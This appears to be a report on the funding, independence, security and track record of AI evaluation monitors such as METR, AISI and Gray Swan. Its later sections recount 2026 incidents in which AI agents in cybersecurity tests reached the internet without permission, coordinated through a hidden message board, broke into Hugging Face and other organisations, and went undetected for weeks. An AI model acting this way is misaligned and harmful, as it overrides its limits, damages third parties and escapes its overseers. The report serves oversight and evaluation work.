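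Under its staff policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), METR writes down every potential conflict of interest and what the staff member contributed to the assessment. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would trust the assessment materially less. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't mitigate. The outsider test covers situations that a fixed list of conflicts would miss, but METR has to guess how its own critics would react.

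METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in the standard. Evaluators must state on its checklist whether they work for the tested company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. When METR assessed research speed at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which the checklist didn't require. The question also misses evaluators who have recently left a company. Tom Cunningham, for example, moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

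This gap is easy to close. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Barring everyone with a recent tie would be a mistake, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. American heart associations have a useful compromise. When they write medical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a monitor could let a former employee explain how a company's systems work while somebody else writes the conclusion.

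Competitors of the company being assessed can also have an interest in the result. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an assessor. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

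Bak-Coleman's broader objection is that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman suggests that few people would trust an inspector of oil companies with similar ties. Rules about individual employees can't fix this problem, and donors' stakes in AI companies ought to be public. The objection doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, though, and METR has published harsh judgements of Anthropic's work. The ties matter less for a score that anyone can reproduce than for METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed, which relies heavily on redacted evidence.

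According to Gray Swan's announcement of the tracker, reprinted in IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), the company pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. AI developers commission separate private evaluations, and readers can report errors.

Gray Swan still has three ties that deserve attention. It developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron models it also tests. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The change log for 2 December 2026 lists a result for a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company is now scoring something that bears its own name. None of this proves bias. A Nemotron model was the easiest of 24 to break in the November competition, a result a sponsor would be unlikely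 to want, although the competition is separate from the benchmarks NVIDIA helped develop. The best protection against bias would be for an unconnected laboratory to rerun a sample of the private tests.

### Staying allowed to test

A monitor with money and good rules can still lose access to the models. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, but testing safeguards requires such attempts. Automated abuse detection can mistake a tester who sends hundreds of requests about chemical weapons for a criminal. If the company closes the account halfway through a test, the monitor loses that model's score and may be unable to rerun older models for comparison. Testers with contacts inside the company can get the ban lifted, so bans do the most damage to testers with no ties to the industry.

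Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held with MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators, along with standard evaluation practices and clearer terminology. Testers need protection both from being sued or prosecuted for breaking the rules of a computer service and from losing their accounts. They need both because a company that promised never to sue could still stop the work by closing an account, and guaranteed access would not rule out a claim for damages.

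Companies reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be testers. Rules can address much of this worry by requiring testers to register their accounts and general purpose in advance, stay away from other people's data, and report dangerous findings privately before publishing anything. The company shouldn't be the only judge of who qualifies, because it could refuse its sharpest critics. A law would protect testers better than a company's promise, because the company can withdraw the promise and it doesn't bind public prosecutors.

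Until such a law exists, a monitor should get written permission that names its accounts and the kinds of tests it will run. It can also arrange a second lawful way to access the same model, for example through a cloud company that resells it. Creating accounts under false names to get around a ban would give the developer an easy reason to dismiss the findings.

FAR.AI has a sensible policy for paid work. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but says it will never accept terms that limit its freedom to comment on publicly available ones. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

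### Two attacks on METR in 2026

Some monitoring organisations have access that criminals want, either to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. A ransomware gang that stole a key to a model without safeguards would immediately have a model that would not refuse to help with its attacks.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published in February, describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information kept in separate groups inside the organisation. But in March, attackers stole an API key, the code that lets software use a company's models, METR (2026) reported in August.

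A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to be reachable from the internet only by people who logged in. The app, which AI had largely written, contained a flaw that silently switched off the login check, leaving the server open for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its key and set up a way to get back into the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

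METR didn't notice the theft sooner partly because its staff were used to heavy use and strange error messages during large evaluations. The internal dashboard also didn't show everyone the requests that had exceeded the usage limit. And because the developer supplied the credits free, METR had no bill to alert it and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that $600,000 is the commercial value of the credits, so METR didn't lose that much cash.

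The theft also shows roughly how much free credits can be worth. At the thief's rate of use, a year of credits would cost about $10 million, more than METR's 2025 budget as given in Impala's profile. METR's normal use may be much lower. But a monitor that accepts no money from developers could still be unable to afford its work without their free credits, so it should publish the commercial value of the credits it gets from each developer.

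In early May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished evaluation data open to queries through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive material had got in by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

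METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. Internal barriers helped in the first, because the researcher whose server the attackers entered had no access to sensitive data or keys. In May, METR was partly lucky. It took the vulnerable entry point offline when it learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

The repairs added to METR's permanent costs because they need people or maintenance every quarter. METR hired a head of security, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from its outside consultants. It also built a separate environment for public websites, expanded its logging and began regular reviews of likely attacks. A funder who pays for tests but cuts security as overhead puts the tests at risk, because developers won't give unreleased models to an organisation that can't protect them.

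### If the organisation closes

A test series can outlast the organisation that started it only if somebody else can run it. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. AISI has also published an open-source evaluation framework. A successor could build on either rather than write its testing software from scratch.

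To continue a series of results, a successor needs the software, the tasks, the human completion times, the grading rules, the raw results and a record of every change. For incident data, it also needs the dated copies of the database. The old team should also write down its informal habits, such as when it treats a crashed run as a failure. It can test the documents by having somebody outside the team rerun one old test from them alone and see whether the score is the same.

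Publishing private test questions when a programme closes would make them useless for testing future models, but deleting them would end the series of results. The monitor can leave an encrypted copy with a university or another monitor, with a written rule on when to open it. A developer's confidentiality terms may also forbid passing on records from unreleased models. Naming a possible successor in the original agreement is much easier than asking the developer for permission once the money has run out.

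The old and new teams should overlap for at least a quarter, during which the new team would retest a weak, a middling and a strong model and both teams would publish their scores. To fund the overlap, the monitor needs a reserve of about three months' costs that it can't spend on anything else. If no successor takes over, the monitor should give the date of the last update on its website and say that the series has ended. Otherwise, readers may take the lack of new warnings as good news.

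### A checklist for funders and readers

A funder can make these items a condition of a grant, and a reader can look for them on the monitor's website:

- the past year's income by source, including the commercial value of free credits from each developer
- how long the reserve would last if the largest payer left, and which work would stop first
- current and recent jobs, consulting, job talks and shareholdings of everyone who worked on an assessment, going back four years, and who wrote the conclusion
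- any part that a tested company played in designing the tests
- a dated list of corrections, marking those that a tested company asked for
- written permission for tests of safeguards, with a second lawful route to each important model
- money for new tests and for security in every quarter's budget
- who would take over each series, and when an outsider last reran one of its tests from the documentation

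## Checking published warnings against what happened in 2026

A well-run monitor can still focus on the wrong risks, so funders and readers should also check how its past warnings turned out. They can list every warning it published in a given period, write down what each one implied about later events, and look up what happened. Each warning gets one of three marks: borne out, not borne out, or too vague to test. A warning whose deadline hasn't arrived is left unmarked until then. Ideally, the person who writes down the implications doesn't yet know the outcomes.

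### The agent intrusions of 2026

The main case for checking these warnings is a series of intrusions by AI agents during cybersecurity testing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service on 12 May, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. In July, agents used the same service as a message board while they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were not involved.

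Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks. OpenAI's account differs slightly and is more useful to people who monitor AI risks. One internal team saw the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in early July did not grasp the significance of either. A security alert set off the full investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet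 access. Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

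| Who ran or commissioned the test | When it began | When the tester found it | Public disclosure | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | Signs in late May, security alert on 19 July | 21 July | Break-in at Hugging Face, use of four accounts on other services |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Access to three organisations' systems |
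| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | 9 September | Access to another outside system |
| Meta | Not public on 7 August | Not public on 7 August | 5 August | Break-in at one unnamed company |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Unsuccessful attempts against real people and organisations |

Meta's case involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for a time-stamped account of when it detected the activity and when it told the victim.

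AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, which the companies did not do in their tests. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, with no known harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The companies then changed their testing. OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models and restricted access to the model mainly responsible for the attack. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside cyber tests of unreleased models, followed by new rules for the organisations that run them. Before every evaluation, testers must check that the environment is sealed. They must also tell the model which systems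 are off limits and monitor runs as they happen, and they should confirm that the task can be solved. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack had never been solved by any of its models.

Problems containing agents continued after August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing, according to Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026).

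A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive declined to appear and that the chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI for an order barring its agents from other people's computers without permission. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter's written testimony also covers patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents.

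### Marking the earlier warnings

The list below includes reassuring findings as well as alarming ones, because readers rely on both.

| Published | Finding | What it implied | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | METR: models can be dangerous before release | Serious trouble could start with an internal model | An unreleased model drove the Hugging Face attack | Borne out |
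| Late 2025 | Concordia AI: GPT and Claude models have low loss-of-control indices | Trouble is likelier with other models | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were behind most known intrusions | Not borne out |
| Late 2025 | AISI: the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months | Models will manage longer attacks | A days-long intrusion in July, then success on Zero Energy | Borne out in direction |
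| Late 2025 | AISI: success on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% | Models might start copying themselves | OpenAI and Anthropic describe no such case | Not borne out so far |
| December 2025 | SaferAI: AI raises expected losses in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack | Higher losses than without AI | No full-year figures for 2026 yet | Open |
| May 2026 | METR: agents inside companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Groups of agents could operate without permission | OpenAI's agents worked together unnoticed | Borne out on a loose reading |
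| May 2026 | METR: such deployments will become much more robust "in the coming months" | They will be harder to detect or stop | OpenAI took days to detect the attack | Too vague |
| May 2026 | Concordia AI: loss-of-control safety is stagnating | Newer models won't be much safer | Several intrusions | Too vague |

METR's main warning came closest of these to what happened, but only if read loosely, because OpenAI's staff had started all the agents for authorised tests. The agents' cooperation and attack were unauthorised, and the people who could have stopped them didn't know. METR had assessed models from February and March, whereas OpenAI began training the model mainly responsible for the attack in May or June. The attack therefore supports METR's general concern but doesn't directly test its assessment of the earlier models.

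The forecast of greater robustness is harder to check because METR gave no measure of robustness and no date. OpenAI's agents kept going for more than a week after rebuilding their message board, but the company then began stopping their runs, so they could be judged either robust or fragile.

AISI's warnings about capability have held up well, although it said its trends report was not a forecast. The report gave eight months as an estimated upper bound on the doubling time, so progress much slower than that would have counted against it. In July, OpenAI concluded that the skills AISI had measured in simulations applied to real systems. AISI could test the trend properly by running 2026 models on the tasks it used in 2025.

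Concordia's May headline could be true of its test scores without predicting any intrusion. Its earlier low indices for GPT and Claude models are more troubling, since anyone who used them to decide which developers to watch would have chosen the wrong ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Concordia had tested public models with their safeguards on, while the intrusions involved later models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have found more intrusions because they looked harder. Readers can infer little from a public model's low index about what the developer's agents may do in its own tests.

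### Did any warning point to test environments?

None of the 2025 and 2026 findings in the table identified test environments as the place where control would fail. METR came closest, with its January 2025 essay on danger before release and its May report on agents inside companies. Many of the 44 agent incidents it collected that spring had also happened during testing, but METR used them to show how agents behave and did not warn that a cybersecurity test could turn into an attack on another company.

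Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that even AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe in its own test. Anthropic says its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. It later found that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

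Monitors probably missed this because they thought of tests as a way to measure danger, and their threat models covered only models already in use. But a cyber test gives a capable model a reason to attack, removes some of its safeguards and may run it thousands of times. This also matters for independent monitors, who run such tests themselves.

### Did cyber misuse rise as predicted?

For misuse, there is good evidence that attackers adopted AI, but not yet that losses rose because of it. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. A developer disclosed the campaign in November 2025, a month before SaferAI published its estimates, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. The campaign casts some doubt on SaferAI's result that AI would reduce the expected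 harm from espionage by a leading state's top unit, because at least one state-sponsored group thought AI worth using. However, this doesn't show that the group did more damage by using it.

Losses are harder to judge. The International AI Safety Report found that AI had contributed little to the growth in data theft, even as models improved quickly on cyber tests. SaferAI's general prediction can't be checked yet, because complete loss figures for 2026 won't be available until 2027 at the earliest. But SaferAI could say now which published figures it will use and how large a rise would support its estimates.

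Halstead and Righetti's forecast about a $10 billion computer worm in 2026 also remains open until 31 December. Because the forecast was conditional, a year without such a worm would be little evidence against it.

Overall, the warnings about what models could do have been much more accurate than the predictions of harm. So far there is little evidence of the crime wave that some might have expected from the cyber scores, but the Hugging Face case showed that the scores were relevant outside the laboratory.

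### Why there are so few clear false alarms

Only two of the eight findings in the table were not borne out, but this reflects how monitors word their warnings more than how accurate the warnings are. Most of the findings left plenty of room for interpretation, and a warning that names no event or date is hard to prove wrong. Even the self-replication result was a test score, and AISI said it had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being asked.

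Hindsight also makes the record of published warnings look better than it was. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed three of the incidents at level 2 on its scale for loss of control. The institute had described these kinds of behaviour in advance, but its scale had no dates or probabilities, and the 2025 database deletion had arguably already reached level 2.

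Vague warnings can also appear correct by chance. If a monitor publishes ten, each with a 20% chance of resembling some later event, there is an 89% chance that at least one will seem to have come true. A check should therefore include every warning from a fixed period. A warning must also predate the event, so Concordia's August headline about a severalfold rise in risk indices can't count as a warning of the July attack.

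A correct warning can also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Anthropic says it found and repaired many flawed training environments in the spring, and suspects that this prevented worse incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated companies. Several public Claude models and a version of the model without the extra training misbehaved less. This supports Anthropic's explanation, but the company ran the experiment itself, and another AI model simulated the responses to the model's actions.

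An outside monitor can rarely run such an experiment, but it can ask for counts of blocked attempts. Anthropic now has software that stops a model when it aggressively probes its test environment. If attempts remain common but intrusions stop, the warning was right and the software is working. If attempts and intrusions both fall close to zero, the models may have improved, or the danger may have been smaller than it seemed.

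The last problem is the small number of cases. The table of intrusions has seven if Anthropic's first three count separately. But all four of Anthropic's cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, Irregular, whose spokesperson said that Meta's case had the "exact same" cause, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The seven cases therefore have about three independent causes. If three independent events occur in a period, a standard 95% interval for the average number expected in such a period runs from 0.6 to 8.8. One event or six in the next such period would not prove that the danger had changed.

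Even the basic facts can differ between records. The OECD monitor has two entries for Meta's intrusion. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property and disruption, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Whether a prediction of harm counts as borne out could depend on which entry is used.

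Of the three models in Anthropic's first three cases, only the newest stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it needed more tests to be confident. That caution was appropriate for such a small sample. If exactly one of three models stops and age has no effect, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be the newest.

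### Measures to commit to in advance

A monitor can make its future track record much easier to judge by publishing a few measures of its own performance every year and stating now how it will calculate them.

The first is the accuracy of its forecasts. Each forecast should specify an event, a deadline, a probability and the source that will be used to settle it. At the Senate hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, guessed that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). His forecast has a deadline and a probability, but it needs a test for when research counts as automated. METR's forecast about robustness could have been written as, for example, "a 60% chance that by 31 December a developer will disclose that its agents cooperated without permission for more than a week before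 the developer intervened".

A single forecast of 60% can't be right or wrong, but a series can have a Brier score:

B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A monitor that gave 80% to each of ten events, seven of which happened, would score 0.22. If it had given 95% to each, it would have scored 0.27, worse than always answering 50%. Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough outcomes for this kind of scoring, so most of the forecasts should be about test results, disclosures and common crimes.

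Speed is easier to measure. A monitor should publish the median and longest times between a model's release and its report on that model, and list the models it never tested. Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 appeared 59 days after the quarter ended, and METR's appeared at least 46 days after its assessment window closed. Those times are reasonable for such work. But the model that drove the Hugging Face attack went from the start of that training to the attack in about ten weeks at most, so a quarterly report could miss the whole period in which such a model is dangerous. For internal models, the monitor should count from the developer's first use of the model, a date it can learn only from the developer.

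Corrections show whether a monitor keeps checking its work. A monitor should report how many corrections it made, who found each error, and how long each error stood. Anthropic made a minor correction, to the name of a test, four days after its July statement. It took 41 days to publish a major one, that there had been a fourth intrusion. A monitor with no corrections may be very accurate or may not have looked for errors, so the number of corrections is most useful alongside the number of results that outsiders have rerun.

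Decisions that cited the findings are the best evidence of influence, but monitors can easily overcount them. OpenAI's July statement cited AISI's tests to explain an attack that had already happened. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* used METR's May report to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation. In its progress report for March to June, METR called that assessment the most rigorous of its kind to date, which may be true but doesn't measure its effect. A monitor should count a decision only when a document shows that somebody changed a release, safeguard, budget or rule because of its findings. It should also list the decisions that turned out badly, because counting only citations gives it a reason to sound alarming.

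Finally, a monitor should publish a list of the year's most serious incidents that none of its warnings covered. It should start from the incidents and search its old reports for each one, because starting from the reports would leave out anything it never thought to look for. For most monitors, the 2026 list would begin with attacks launched from test environments.
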